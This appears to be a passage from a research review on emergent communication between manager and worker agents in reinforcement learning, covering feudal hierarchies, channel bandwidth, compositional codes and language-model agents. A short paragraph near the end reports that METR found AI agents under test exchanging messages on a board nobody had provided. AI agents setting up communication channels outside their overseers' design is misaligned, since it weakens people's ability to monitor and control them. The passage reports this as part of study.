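*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) uses a task much closer to the four-room game. A speaker sees the colour of the target landmark but cannot move and cannot see the listener. The listener sees where all the landmarks are but not which one is the target. An episode lasts 25 steps. The largest version has 12 landmarks, so a message that names one of them carries about 3.6 bits.

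Ahilan and Dayan made the speaker a manager and the listener its worker. At every step, the manager's reward was the negative distance between the worker and the true target. The worker's reward was the negative distance to whichever landmark the manager named in its message, even if it was the wrong one. The two levels learned separately, with no gradients between them. By the end of training, the manager named the correct target every time.

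For comparison, the experimenters trained pairs that shared a single reward, the negative distance to the true target. These listeners received no subgoal reward that fixed the meaning of a message, so any code they used was emergent. The pairs were trained with either DDPG, which trains each agent on its own observations and actions, or MADDPG, which gives each agent a value estimator that uses all agents' observations and actions during training. A listener that receives no useful information does best by waiting near the centre of the landmarks, and the last column gives the reward for doing so. Rewards closer to zero are better.

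| Listeners | Landmarks | Subgoal reward | Shared reward, MADDPG | Shared reward, DDPG | Centre of the landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

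The emergent code did as well as the assigned one when training used MADDPG and there was one listener and up to six landmarks. With 12 landmarks it did much worse. The MADDPG pair was still changing after 100,000 episodes, so more training might have narrowed the gap. With five or ten listeners, however, MADDPG had levelled off at about the reward listeners would get by standing in the middle. A shared reward gives each listener little information in a large group. If one of ten listeners reads its message correctly, the average improves by only a tenth of that listener's gain, while the other nine listeners' movements add noise.

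The subgoal reward was not enough by itself. Ahilan and Dayan also made the manager repeat each message for eight steps and trained the worker for 10,000 episodes before the manager began to learn. During this pretraining, the manager sent goals more or less at random, and the worker practised reaching all of them. Pretraining helped, but even without it the system beat both comparison methods. Repetition mattered more, because without it an untrained manager keeps changing its message and the worker has no time to reach any goal. On the 12-landmark task, the system without repetition did only about as well as MADDPG, and adding repetition to MADDPG made almost no difference.

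This last result suggests that steady messages help mainly when the listener has a way to learn what they mean. A subgoal reward gives the worker a way to do this from the first episode. Twelve symbols can be matched to twelve landmarks in 12! (about 479 million) ways, so specifying one matching takes almost 29 bits. The designers choose the matching for the worker when they map messages to rewards. The manager still has to discover which message goes with which colour, but its partner's responses become steadily more predictable, so its position is much like that of the sender in Chauhan and Bera's runs with a trained receiver.

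For the same reason, the code is assigned rather than emergent, and the manager learns which order to give. A second task shows this more clearly because the manager has to make decisions as well as pass on a fact. Three workers must cover three of six landmarks without colliding, and only the manager can see which three are targets. The workers covered more than twice as many targets as with MADDPG and collided less than a quarter as often. In a version where one worker was lighter and therefore faster, the manager sent it to the farthest target in every test episode. Each message still named a landmark, as the designers had specified, but the manager learned for itself which worker to send to each landmark.

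A small matrix game in the same paper shows why rewarding obedience makes coordination easier. Two players each choose A or B and earn 1 if their choices differ, so there are two equally good solutions and the players have no reason to prefer either. If the first player can announce which action will earn the second player a reward, the second player takes that action and the first takes the other. Agents developing their own code must also settle on one of several equally good solutions, but none of them can break the tie by changing another agent's reward. Ahilan and Dayan say that how agents might construct and agree on their own language for goals is an important question for later work.

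### When the worker's gradient reaches the manager

When a worker fails to reach a goal, the manager cannot tell whether the goal was bad or the worker was not yet able to reach it. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to the problem of two agents learning to send and interpret messages at the same time. They treat the goal as a message and, as in DIAL, pass gradients from the receiver (the worker) back to the sender (the manager).

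In the usual arrangement, the manager maximises the environment's reward η_m and the worker maximises a subgoal reward η_w. Kreidieh and colleagues change the manager's objective to

η′_m = η_m + λη_w

and calculate how a slight change in the goal would have changed the worker's expected subgoal reward. The manager then adjusts its goals partly in that direction. With λ = 0 the levels learn separately, as before. The best settings in the experiments were small, between 0.005 and 0.02.

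In one task, a simulated four-legged robot collects apples, worth 1 each, and avoids bombs, worth −1 each. The new method reached a return of 4.10, against 3.04 for the same hierarchy without the shared gradient. On a simulated highway, where some cars are automated and meant to dissolve traffic jams, the new method returned 4,546, against 3,852 without the shared gradient. In a maze, the shared gradient made no difference for a goal straight ahead but sped up learning for harder goals. It also made the worker's behaviour change less from one stage of training to the next, so the manager trained with a more stable worker.

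Larger values of λ slowed learning and eventually stopped it, probably because the manager then put too much weight on setting goals the worker could already meet. In this hierarchy the gradient comes from the subgoal reward, whereas in DIAL it comes from the receiver's error in predicting the task's reward. The manager can therefore learn from the gradient which goals are easy to satisfy, but the two levels can't use it to change what a goal means, because the formula for the subgoal reward stays fixed.

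The study has a true hierarchy but does not meet the other two conditions. Its goals are continuous vectors, the worker always receives a subgoal reward, and most tasks give rewards throughout the episode. The hierarchical message-passing policies of 2025 also use a subgoal reward.

### Absolute and relative codes

A hierarchy can also help agents that communicate as peers. Ossenkopf, Jorgensen and Geihs (2019), in *When Does Communication Learning Need Hierarchical Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with the Dungeon Lever Game, in which agents communicate some steps before they carry out the actions they have to coordinate. An extension of DIAL gives the agents a hierarchical policy, which separates communication and coordination from the choice of individual actions. Ossenkopf and colleagues conclude that separating tasks with different time scales was necessary for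 learning to succeed. Their result is about communication between agents and does not show whether the levels of a hierarchy develop a code of their own.

In the later experiment of *Which Language Evolves Between Heterogeneous Agents* (Ossenkopf and Luck, 2022), a planner sends messages to a mover. Once per episode, the planner receives the absolute coordinates of a curved path across a square field. It turns the path into 100 messages, each made of two real numbers with no predefined meaning. At each time step, the mover gets one message, sees its own position and chooses a small move in any direction. Its reward depends on how close it is to the next point on the path.

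The planner does not learn from that reward. Each real episode would give it one example for the mover's hundred, and it has a hundred messages to choose at once. By Ossenkopf and Luck's estimate, this leaves it more than 10,000 times worse off than the mover, so they expected ordinary policy gradients to fail. They train it by simulation:

1. The planner writes messages for a path it has seen before.
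2. The current mover acts on them in a learned model of the environment.
3. The training program measures how far the mover ends up from where it should be.
4. The error passes back through the model and the mover to the planner, over a short stretch of the path only, so that each message answers mainly for the next few steps.

This loop updates only the planner. The mover learns separately, using its real reward. For each real episode, the planner gets 300 of these updates and the mover gets 200 of its own.

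Two quite different codes appeared. In some runs, messages for nearby points on the field were close together, which suggests an absolute code for where the mover should be. In another run, nearly all messages fell into four clusters, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). Ossenkopf and Luck think that these worked roughly like the words for up, down, left and right, a relative code for which way the mover should go. Although the channel was continuous, four clusters amount to only 2 bits per step. Many other runs produced codes in between.

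An absolute code is easier for the planner, whose input is already in absolute coordinates, and a relative code is easier for the mover, whose actions are relative. Since either can do the extra work of translating for the other, Ossenkopf and Luck attribute which code emerges to the random starting point. They show examples of each code but don't report how often each occurred, so the experiment shows that both can arise but not how likely each is.

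Topographic similarity, which compares distances between messages with distances between positions, rose during the first 150 episodes of a typical run and then fell, while the mover kept getting better at following the path. Under a relative code, two points at opposite ends of the field may both require a step to the left and so get the same message, which makes the similarity low however orderly the code is. Ossenkopf and Luck recognise this limitation and leave open how else to measure such structure. One could also compare messages with the required steps instead of the positions, since a relative code should then score highly.

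Another experiment added an untrained mover every 150 episodes, because newcomers had encouraged orderly languages in earlier work. The language stayed orderly, with high similarity, but performance fell with each newcomer and did not recover to its previous level. The interval matches the length of the initial rise in similarity, so the newcomers may have kept training in its early phase.

### Fewer messages, broader meanings

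In the path-following task, the planner still sent a message for every step. Unger and Bruni (2020), in *Generalizing Emergent Communication*, varied how often the sender could send a message. Their receiver moves through a small grid world and must go to an object of a given type and colour. It sees only its own cell and the one in front of it. The sender sees the whole grid but does not know the instruction. It sends one message every n steps, with n between 1 and 64. An episode lasts at most 64 steps, so at the largest interval the sender can send only one message per episode, like the manager in the four-room game.

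A message consists of eight symbols from an alphabet of eight, which gives 24 bits. The receiver learns from the environment's own reward. The platform, BabyAI, normally gives this only when an agent completes its instruction. No gradient passes from the receiver to the sender, and the symbols have no assigned meaning. The sender is paid in an unusual way, however. Its target for each message is

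R + γV_r

where R is the reward at the next step and V_r is the receiver's own estimate of the return it can expect after getting the message. A good message makes the receiver expect to finish sooner, and the sender gets credit at once instead of at the end of the episode.

This differs from a purely final reward because each of the sender's messages is evaluated. It also differs from a subgoal reward because it doesn't reward obedience or specify what a message means. In principle, a sender could benefit from messages that make the receiver too optimistic, but that advantage should disappear over time because the receiver's estimate is learned from actual outcomes. Unger and Bruni point to a more practical weakness, which is that the estimate becomes less accurate when it has to cover many steps.

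A receiver without messages can still find the object every time by searching, so the experimenters measured how many steps each episode took. With messages at every step, the pair was nearly as fast as a receiver that could see the whole grid. The benefit shrank as the interval between messages, n, grew. Most of it was gone by n = 8, where the learning curves looked much like those for n = 64.

The meanings of the messages also changed. With a message at every step, the sender used 495 different messages in the simplest grid, and the common ones stood for single moves. After the most frequent message, the receiver always turned right. After the next two, it always moved forward, so those two were synonyms. The receiver never turned left, so it made some extra turns, but the match between messages and moves was still nearly optimal.

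When the sender sent one message per episode, the common messages stood for whole strategies. The most frequent message made the receiver go straight until it met a wall, then turn left, and continue this way around the edge of the grid. Another also made it turn left at walls but added occasional turns in open space. The same message produced different moves in different situations, as expected when a manager sends messages rarely and the worker has to choose the individual moves. To predict the receiver's next move, a probe would therefore need both the message and whether the receiver was facing a wall.

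Unger and Bruni reasonably describe these meanings as more abstract, but the abstraction does not come from a lack of bits. The simplest grid has 36 cells, so the object's position and the receiver's position and heading have 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 combinations, which take about 12.3 bits, half of what a message can hold. The sender could therefore have told the receiver exactly where the object was. But to use such a message, the receiver would have had to keep track of its own movements while seeing only two cells. Touring the walls is much easier. The code may therefore reflect what the receiver could do with a message, or what the pair managed to learn from a poor training signal, more than the channel's capacity.

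This experiment is the closest of the manager-worker experiments to the four-room game. It has a slow level and a fast one, its messages have no assigned meanings, and at least the receiver is rewarded for the result. It also shows that the problem becomes much harder with one message per episode, since the codes that formed helped much less than step-by-step instructions.

### Messages that the worker may ignore

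*TAG* (Paolo, Benechehab and colleagues, 2025) drops goals altogether. Each level of a hierarchy treats the level below as its environment. An upper agent's action becomes an extra input to the agents below it, which learn for themselves how to use it. The lowest level receives the environment's reward, and each level above receives the sum of the rewards below. Every level learns separately, with no gradients passing between levels and no reward for following instructions.

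In the versions with discrete messages, an upper agent sends each agent below it one of five or six symbols (the paper gives both numbers), or between 2.3 and 2.6 bits. Other versions send two real numbers. In the tests, four agents have to either spread out over an area without colliding or work together to keep an object balanced. The system has a hierarchy and, in some versions, a narrow channel, but the environment gives rewards during the episode rather than only for the outcome.

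In the spreading task, only the three-level hierarchies matched a hand-written solution. Two-level hierarchies reached about the same reward as agents that learned independently without a manager, but they reached it faster. The independent agents are roughly a baseline without communication, and compared with them, messages from a single manager sped up learning but added little to the final result. The three-level hierarchies also contain more networks, so their advantage may not come from a better code.

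To test whether the workers used their messages, Paolo and colleagues recorded which symbol most often accompanied each of a worker's actions. The pairing stayed the same over many episodes, drifting only slowly during training. When they compared a worker's actions with the symbols meant for a different worker, the pairing changed in every episode. They take this as evidence that information flows down the hierarchy. Workers in this framework can ignore their manager, so a stable response is more informative than it would be in FeUdal Networks, where workers are not free to do so.

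The manager sees everything its workers see, so a worker's actions could be correlated with the symbols it receives only because both depend on the same observation. Comparing one worker's actions with another's symbols cannot rule this out, because the other worker has different observations. Replacing a worker's symbols with random ones would be a better test.

Paolo and colleagues also let one system learn what to send upwards. Each lower agent compressed its observations into eight numbers with an autoencoder trained without using reward. This system did best in the balancing task, but in the spreading task it did worse than systems that passed observations up unchanged. These results fit the theory that a faithful summary of an observation may not be a useful message.

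### Who supplies the meaning

In the hierarchies that use a subgoal reward, the designers set the meaning of the messages. Experiments with these hierarchies show much about how to choose goals and train a worker to follow them, but little about whether two levels would invent a code. The remaining systems show that a manager and a worker, or a slow sender and a fast receiver, can develop shared meanings that no one gave them. With six landmarks, a code developed this way worked as well as an assigned one.

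All of these experiments gave the agents help that an outcome-only reward does not provide. The landmark pairs and the mover earned a reward based on distance at every step, the planner learned from gradients through the mover, and Unger and Bruni's sender received the receiver's estimate after each message. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a final reward of 1 or 0 would have been enough. The 12-landmark task could test this directly if the listener started out able to reach any landmark but with no experience of messages, and both agents earned a reward only for where the listener ended up.

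| System | Upper level's training signal | Lower level's training signal | Gradients between levels | Channel | What the messages came to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vezhnevets and colleagues, full system | Game reward | Game reward plus subgoal reward | None | Continuous, 16 numbers after the linear map | Directions in a learned space, by design |
| Vezhnevets and colleagues, no subgoal reward | Game reward, through the worker | Game reward | Worker to manager | Same | Not tested; lower scores |
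| Ahilan and Dayan, feudal system | Distance to the true target | Distance to the landmark named | None | 3.6 bits with 12 landmarks, each message repeated for 8 steps | Landmarks, by design |
| Kreidieh and colleagues | Environment reward plus a share of the worker's | Subgoal reward | Worker to manager | Continuous goal | Goals, by design |
| Ossenkopf and Luck | Distance from the path in simulation | Distance from the path | Mover to planner | Two real numbers per step | Positions, directions or a mixture |
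| Unger and Bruni | Next reward plus the receiver's estimate | Environment reward | None | 24 bits every 1 to 64 steps | Single moves when frequent, strategies when rare |
| Paolo and colleagues, discrete version | Sum of the rewards below | Environment reward | None | 2.3 to 2.6 bits per worker | Stable pairing with the worker's actions |

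## Experiments that vary how much a message can hold

A common claim is that a narrower channel makes learned codes easier to read. Tests of this claim need to specify which limit they vary, because researchers use "bandwidth" for four different things: how many symbols the sender can choose from, how many symbols a message contains, how often the sender can send a message, and how much noise or penalty each message incurs.

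With K symbols, L symbols per message and n messages per episode, a channel can carry up to

n × L × log₂ K

bits per episode. If noise deletes each symbol with probability λ, only a fraction 1 − λ of this capacity remains on average. A price leaves the capacity unchanged but makes the sender pay for using it.

Channels of equal capacity can still behave differently. In the four-room game, the manager could use 2 bits to name the room by sending one of four symbols, two binary digits at the start, or one digit at the start and another halfway through. With the last method, the worker can act on the first digit and then forget it, but an outsider would see the same digit mean "north" at one moment and "east" at another.

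Most of the experiments below date from 2017 to 2022. The work on noise, penalizing information and retrieving parts of an observation dates from 2025 and 2026.

### Number of symbols

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence for narrow channels. In its game, an answerer sees an object that has one of four colours, one of four styles and one of four shapes, giving 64 possible objects. A questioner cannot see the object but must report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. Each agent receives a reward of 1 if the questioner names both values correctly and −10 if not. The channel is narrow and the reward depends only on the outcome, but the agents are peers rather than layers.

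Kottur and colleagues trained pairs on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest. Every version reached 100 per cent on the training objects.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer has memory | Bits in two answers | Both values right on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 12 | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 7.2 | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 4 | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. For example, "14, 31" and "40, 1" both meant a red filled triangle. Such a code has no entry for an object that was not in training. *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019), a follow-up on the same game, illustrates the problem with an agent that says 1 for a purple solid square and 2 for a purple solid circle. The partner cannot tell from the symbol 2 that the new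 object is purple.

With twelve answer symbols available, the questioner conveyed the whole task in its first symbol, and the answerer used its two answers together to pick out one of the 16 possible pairs of values. The second answer had no meaning without the first. The agents did not use a separate answer symbol for each colour, style and shape, although twelve were enough to do so.

Single symbols stood for single attributes and values only in the last version. Each question was about one attribute, and each answer gave that attribute's value. This is a compositional code, in which the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts.

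In this version, Kottur and colleagues cut the answer symbols to four and removed the answerer's memory of the first round at the same time. The experiment therefore cannot show which change mattered, but a count of the perfect codes suggests that both did.

Suppose the answerer keeps its memory and has four symbols. Two answers then have 16 combinations, exactly enough for the 16 pairs of values in a task. Any of the 16! (about 21 trillion) one-to-one matchings of combinations to pairs works, but only 2 × 4! × 4! = 1,152 of them use one answer for each attribute.

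Suppose instead that the answerer has no memory but has at least eight symbols. The 64 objects could fill an eight-by-eight grid in any order, with one of eight letters on each cell, so that every letter appears once in each row and column. If the answerer replies to the first question with the object's row, to the second with its column and to the third with its letter, any two answers identify the object, but no answer names a colour, style or shape.

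With four symbols and no memory, neither workaround is possible. Two answers can distinguish only 16 cases, so each of the three possible combinations of attributes needs its own pair of questions. Every question then belongs to two pairs. If a question is used for both colour-and-shape and colour-and-style, its answer can give only the colour, because information about shape or style would waste capacity that one of the two tasks needs.

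In this game, a perfect pair has to use a compositional code only if the channel is exactly as wide as the answer and the answerer has no memory. The count covers only what perfect pairs can do, so a run with four symbols and an answerer with memory would still be informative about what networks tend to learn.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of symbols more widely. Their agents sent one symbol out of a set of up to 256, a string of up to 32 binary digits, or a list of real numbers. The effect on success depended on the task:

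- In the first task, five agents must each choose a different lever out of five. Success generally rose with the number of possible messages, and 32-digit strings did best among the discrete messages. With single symbols, success fell once there were more than 128 to choose from.
- In the second, four predators must cooperate to catch prey. Strings of 32 digits did as well as real numbers. At equal numbers of possible messages, single symbols did slightly better than strings.
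- In the third, three walking robots carry a package. Longer strings did worse, and a set of 32 single symbols did best among the single-symbol channels. With 256 symbols, the robots did worse than robots that could not communicate at all.

The number of bits a message can hold doesn't fully explain these results, since a choice among 256 symbols carries only 8 bits, far fewer than a 32-digit string. A likely reason large sets do badly is that a network has to learn each symbol separately and most symbols come up rarely, whereas the same digits recur in many different strings.

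The channels could also carry more information than their nominal size. Each agent received a weighted sum of the others' messages, along with the weights. These weights are real numbers that depend partly on what the other agents observe, so they form a side channel. When Li and colleagues replaced the learned weights with equal ones, performance fell much more with discrete messages than with continuous ones. They suggest that continuous messages can make up for missing weights. The learned weights may also have been carrying information that the discrete messages could not. None of the three tasks has a hierarchy, and the predators and the robots earn rewards throughout the episode.

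### Message length

Human languages tend to use short words for common things, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues tested whether networks do the same when long messages carry no penalty. A speaker receives one of 1,000 inputs and sends a message, and a listener must name the input. The most common input comes up 13 per cent of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often.

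They tested alphabets of 3 to 1,000 symbols and maximum message lengths of 2 to 30. With a limit of 30, nearly all messages were close to the limit, and the networks used the longest ones for the most common inputs, the opposite of what people do. The table gives average lengths for an alphabet of 40 symbols, with common inputs counting for more.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
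| English words | 3.68 |
| Learned code with a length penalty | 7.22 |
| Distinct messages typed at random | 21.30 |
| Learned code without a penalty | 29.40 |

The preference for long messages seems to come from the listener. An untrained speaker doesn't favor long messages, and its output is no different from random typing. But an untrained listener's internal states differ more after the long learned messages than after shorter ones. Long messages are therefore easier for the listener to tell apart from the start, and nothing in the training signal discouraged them. The extra symbols added little variety, since the speakers often repeated the same symbol several times in a row.

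Penalizing messages in proportion to their length restored the human pattern, but learning was slower and fewer runs succeeded. When the penalty was too high, training failed altogether. *LazImpa* (2020) obtained an efficient code more reliably by combining a "lazy" speaker, which is penalized for length, with an "impatient" listener, which is trained to identify the input as early as possible. Both changes were necessary. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reviews this work and likewise concludes that longer messages help a listener when length is not penalized, and that short words for common things appear only once training rewards efficiency.

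Tight limits on message length also made learning harder. Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents needed far more possible messages than inputs. Even in the configurations they selected for analysis, an average of only 25 out of 48 runs succeeded. The urn learners in signalling games likewise failed less often when they had spare symbols. Training may therefore fail to find a perfect code when the channel has just enough room for one.

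These experiments have no hierarchy, and their training does not rely only on outcomes. The speaker learns from how well the listener did, but the listener is told the right answer after every message.

### How often the sender can send

A manager sends messages less often than its worker acts, so message frequency is the kind of bandwidth that matters most in a hierarchy. *Over-communicate no more* (Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues, 2022) tests message frequency in a small maze. A speaker sees the whole maze, while a listener sees either nothing or only the three cells directly ahead. The goal is in one of four corners, and the shortest route takes nine steps. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the listener reaches the goal within 100 steps and nothing otherwise.

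In the standard version, the speaker sends one of five symbols at every step. In another version, it writes a message of one to three symbols at the start, and the listener receives this same message at every step. The speaker then acts as a manager, making one decision that the listener carries out over many steps. This version meets all three conditions, with two trained levels, a final reward and a channel of 2.3 to 7 bits per episode. It is therefore the closest experiment yet to the four-room game, although Kalinowska and colleagues report it only in an appendix and do not present it as a hierarchy.

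| What the speaker sends | Possible messages | Bits | Best pair, when the listener can see three cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol per step | 5 per step | 2.3 per step | Takes the shortest route |
| One symbol at the start | 5 | 2.3 | Needs 12 steps instead of 9 |
| Three symbols at the start | 125 | 7.0 | Has a separate message for each corner |

A final reward was enough for a code to form, even with one message per episode. But learning was slow, and the average pair did worse than pairs with a message at every step. Listeners that saw nothing never learned to solve the task from a single message, which would have required them to count their own steps to know when to turn.

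When each message was one of five symbols, the best pair's symbol reliably indicated whether the first turn was left or right, but not whether the corner was at the top or the bottom. This is partial pooling, and as in the signalling games, it arose even though there were enough symbols to give each of the four corners its own. With 125 possible messages, the best pair found all four corners, which again suggests that having more messages than necessary helps learning.

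Kalinowska and colleagues conclude that agents learn to communicate more easily when the listener can act on a message at once. Credit assignment supports this conclusion, because a symbol sent at a junction affects the next move, while a symbol sent at the start has to control two later turns. Frequent messages also give the channel more capacity, about 21 bits over nine steps, so comparing them with a single symbol doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of capacity. But limited capacity can't explain why learning was slow with three symbols, because 7 bits are far more than the agents need to distinguish four corners.

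The meanings also depended on the situation. One symbol could mean "go up" in a corridor and "turn right" at a junction. When the agents had memory, a speaker might repeat a symbol over the first four steps to signal an upcoming turn.

### Prices and noise

In the same maze, Kalinowska and colleagues penalized the speaker by 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 for every message except one symbol that served as silence. With this penalty, few pairs learned to solve the task reliably. The speakers sent very little from early in training, when the listeners had not yet learned to use the messages and silence was the only way to avoid the penalty.

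The urn learners in the hierarchical signalling games responded differently. A higher penalty for signalling made efficient signalling more common. But in those games at least one sender always had to signal, so the agents could not avoid the penalty by not signalling.

Introducing the penalty on messages only after a pair had learned to communicate kept it from harming learning. But the pairs went on sending almost as many messages as before, and the agents seldom changed a code once it worked.

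Making the listener stand still for a step whenever it asks for a message worked better. In this version, the listener receives messages only on request. With a view of three cells and no memory, listeners asked an average of 2.06 times per episode, against an ideal of 2, one for each junction. Without any view, they asked 9.76 times, against an ideal of 9. They still reached the goal reliably. The training signal remains outcome-only, because the only penalty for a delay is that a later reward counts for slightly less.

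*SANEmerg* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a system for mobile networks, penalises both the size of a message and the information in it. One agent observes what a phone user is doing, such as gaming or watching a film, and another allocates radio capacity. Training gives each component of the message an importance score, so that the sender can drop the least useful components when the link is slow. A second term limits how much the message can reveal about the sender's observation, much like the penalty per bit in theory. The system reached about 96 per cent accuracy at 250 bits per second, while a baseline with autoencoder messages reached about 76 per cent at 750. The two systems also used different neural networks, so the penalties may not account for the whole gain. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether anyone could read the messages.

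Unlike a penalty for sending messages, noise encourages the sender to say more. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) trained a speaker to describe a photograph in ten symbols from an alphabet of 20. The listener had to find the photograph among up to 1,024 candidates in training and 4,096 in tests. Both received 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. During training, the channel masked each symbol with a probability of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the speaker never found out which symbols had got through. The reward depends only on the outcome, but the system has no hierarchy, and the channel is fairly wide at 43 bits per message.

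| Success with 4,096 candidates | No noise in test | Half the symbols masked in test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without noise | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Trained with half the symbols masked | 0.97 | 0.68 |

The speakers had learned to build redundancy into their messages. Pairs trained with noise still succeeded about 75 per cent of the time when five of the ten symbols were masked, roughly as often as pairs trained without noise did when one symbol was masked. Pairs trained without noise seemed to rely on every symbol, and losing the first one often lowered their success rate the most.

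The learned codes succeeded less often than the best possible code would. To pick out one of 4,096 candidates, the listener needs 12 bits, which takes at least three surviving symbols. When the channel masks half the symbols at random, three or more survive about 95 per cent of the time, so a perfect code could succeed about that often. The measured rate was 68 per cent. When the channel masks three quarters, no code could succeed much more than half the time, and the measured rates were between 30 and 40 per cent.

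### Does a narrower channel make a code easier to read?

The simplest argument for narrow channels is that an outsider has fewer entries to list. In the question-and-answer game, the compositional code with four answer symbols has 12 entries, four for each of three questions. An arbitrary code with the same four symbols would need 16 entries for each of three tasks, or 48 in total. With 64 symbols there are 4,096 possible pairs of answers, many of which mean the same thing.

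The second argument is that a sender with few symbols has to reuse them, which favours messages made of meaningful parts. Kottur and colleagues' results fit this argument, but reuse does not always produce such parts. With 12 symbols, the answerer used the same symbols for quite different things in different tasks. Parts with stable meanings emerged only when the alphabet was smaller and memory was also removed.

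Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, expected compositional codes to appear only within a certain range of network size and bandwidth. They found evidence for a lower limit, below which such codes do not appear, but none for an upper limit, which they describe as an open question.

Later work has sometimes overstated this result. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) credits Resnick and colleagues with showing that too much capacity lets agents memorise instead of learning compositional structure, and uses this to argue that its own narrow channel favours structured codes. Resnick and colleagues found no evidence for such an upper limit on capacity.

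A lower limit on message capacity makes sense, because naming every part of a situation requires enough bits. Describing an object with three attributes, each with four possible values, takes 6 bits. If a message holds only 4 bits and the receiver cannot ask questions, some objects must share a message, and the code may leave out the fact an outsider is looking for.

Narrow channels have three further drawbacks as an aid to interpreting messages. One is pooling, where the same symbol covers several situations that the speaker can tell apart. In the maze, the single symbol at the start was easy to interpret as "left" or "right", but an outsider who understood it still could not tell which corner held the goal, even though the speaker knew.

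A small set of symbols can also carry many meanings, because the meaning of a symbol can depend on its context. Even in Kottur and colleagues' most orderly code, the answer 1 meant "blue" after the question about colour and "triangle" after the question about shape. Someone who recorded only the answers could not have told which was meant. In the maze, the context was the listener's position, and in Unger and Bruni's grid world it was whether the receiver faced a wall.

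The last problem is that a dense code, one that wastes no capacity, may give each symbol a meaning only in combination with the others, so studying symbols one at a time reveals little. One of the hierarchical signalling games produced such a code, in which a signal identified the animal only to someone who already knew its colour. Vital and colleagues' messages without noise also seem to have been dense, since masking one symbol did so much harm.

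Two constraints that both reduce how much a pair can usefully send can therefore have opposite effects on density. A length penalty removes redundancy, while noise leads the speaker to add it. Redundancy gives an outsider several chances to pick up the same information but doesn't make it easier to interpret. The speakers in Chaabouni and colleagues' work repeated themselves at great length, but the meaning of each message was still arbitrary.

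Li and colleagues made the most direct measurements across different message widths. In the predator task, they trained classifiers to predict an agent's actions from the messages it sent or received. Predictions from received messages generally became more accurate as messages got wider. For sent messages, single symbols gave the least accurate predictions, and strings of 32 digits gave more accurate predictions than real numbers. Wider messages were easier to decode by this measure, but messages score higher on it when they contain more information about behaviour, and a classifier can use patterns that a person would struggle to describe.

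Li and colleagues also let a person choose one predator's messages from 16 possibilities. The person looked up the predator's current observation on a chart of earlier observations, each labelled with the message an agent had sent, and picked the message the agent would most likely have sent. The team did slightly worse than when the agent chose its own messages, but better than with random ones. This shows that a person can use a 4-bit code by imitation, without necessarily knowing what the messages mean. They ran this test at only one width, so we can't tell from it whether a narrower channel helped. To find out, an experimenter would have to train the same pair at several widths, keep its memory and reward unchanged, and give an outsider the same number of examples of each code.

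A designer can also get short, readable messages without relying on a narrow channel. In *HiComm*, a receiver asks for one part of another agent's observation, and the sender returns that part unchanged, along with its position in the observation. This reduced the data per receiver in each episode by a factor of up to 23 compared with a learned baseline. In a simulated cyberattack, one version of the system earned 1,941 points using 7.7 kilobytes per receiver in each 500-step episode. Two methods with learned messages earned 1,692 points using 36.8 kilobytes and 1,554 points using 134.2 kilobytes.

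Anyone who knows how the observations are organised can read these messages, but the agents did not invent the code. They learned only what to ask for and whom to ask, helped by an extra training term that favours information the receiver lacks. The channel carries about 15 bytes per step, some sixty times as much as the four symbols in the four-room game, so it is not especially narrow either.

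## Language models and reasoning networks trained on final answers

In the experiments described so far, messages had no meaning at first, and the question was whether reward would give them one. Language models learn to predict human text before any reward training begins, so a manager and a worker built from them share a language from the first episode. The question for these systems is whether training on final answers changes what their messages mean.

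Messages between language models are not evidence of a new code. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents under test had exchanged messages the previous month on a board that nobody had provided. The incident does not show that the agents learned a code from reward, because they could already write when the test began. Finding such a code would require comparing messages from before and after training on outcomes.

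### How far reward could change a vocabulary

Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the experiments below, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words). Suppose a manager randomly reassigned the meanings of all these tokens, and its worker had to learn the new meanings from final rewards of 1 or 0. There are 128,000! possible reassignments, so identifying the right one takes log₂(128,000!), or about 2 million bits. A final reward conveys at most 1 bit, so even a perfect learner would need about 2 million episodes. If the manager swapped the meanings of two tokens instead, identifying the swap would take only about 33 bits. Final rewards are therefore more likely to produce a few private conventions than a whole new language.

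The manager and worker also have little to gain by abandoning ordinary language. If only the manager changes how it uses words, the worker misinterprets its messages and both lose reward, so ordinary language is an equilibrium in the signalling-game sense. Starting from ordinary language resembles Chauhan and Bera's runs with a trained receiver, where one side already responded to messages.

Designers often add a further restraint. They subtract a penalty from the reward,

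R − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where D_KL measures how far the model's token probabilities π have moved from those of the original model, π_ref. Like a price per bit, this penalty means that training is no longer strictly outcome-only.

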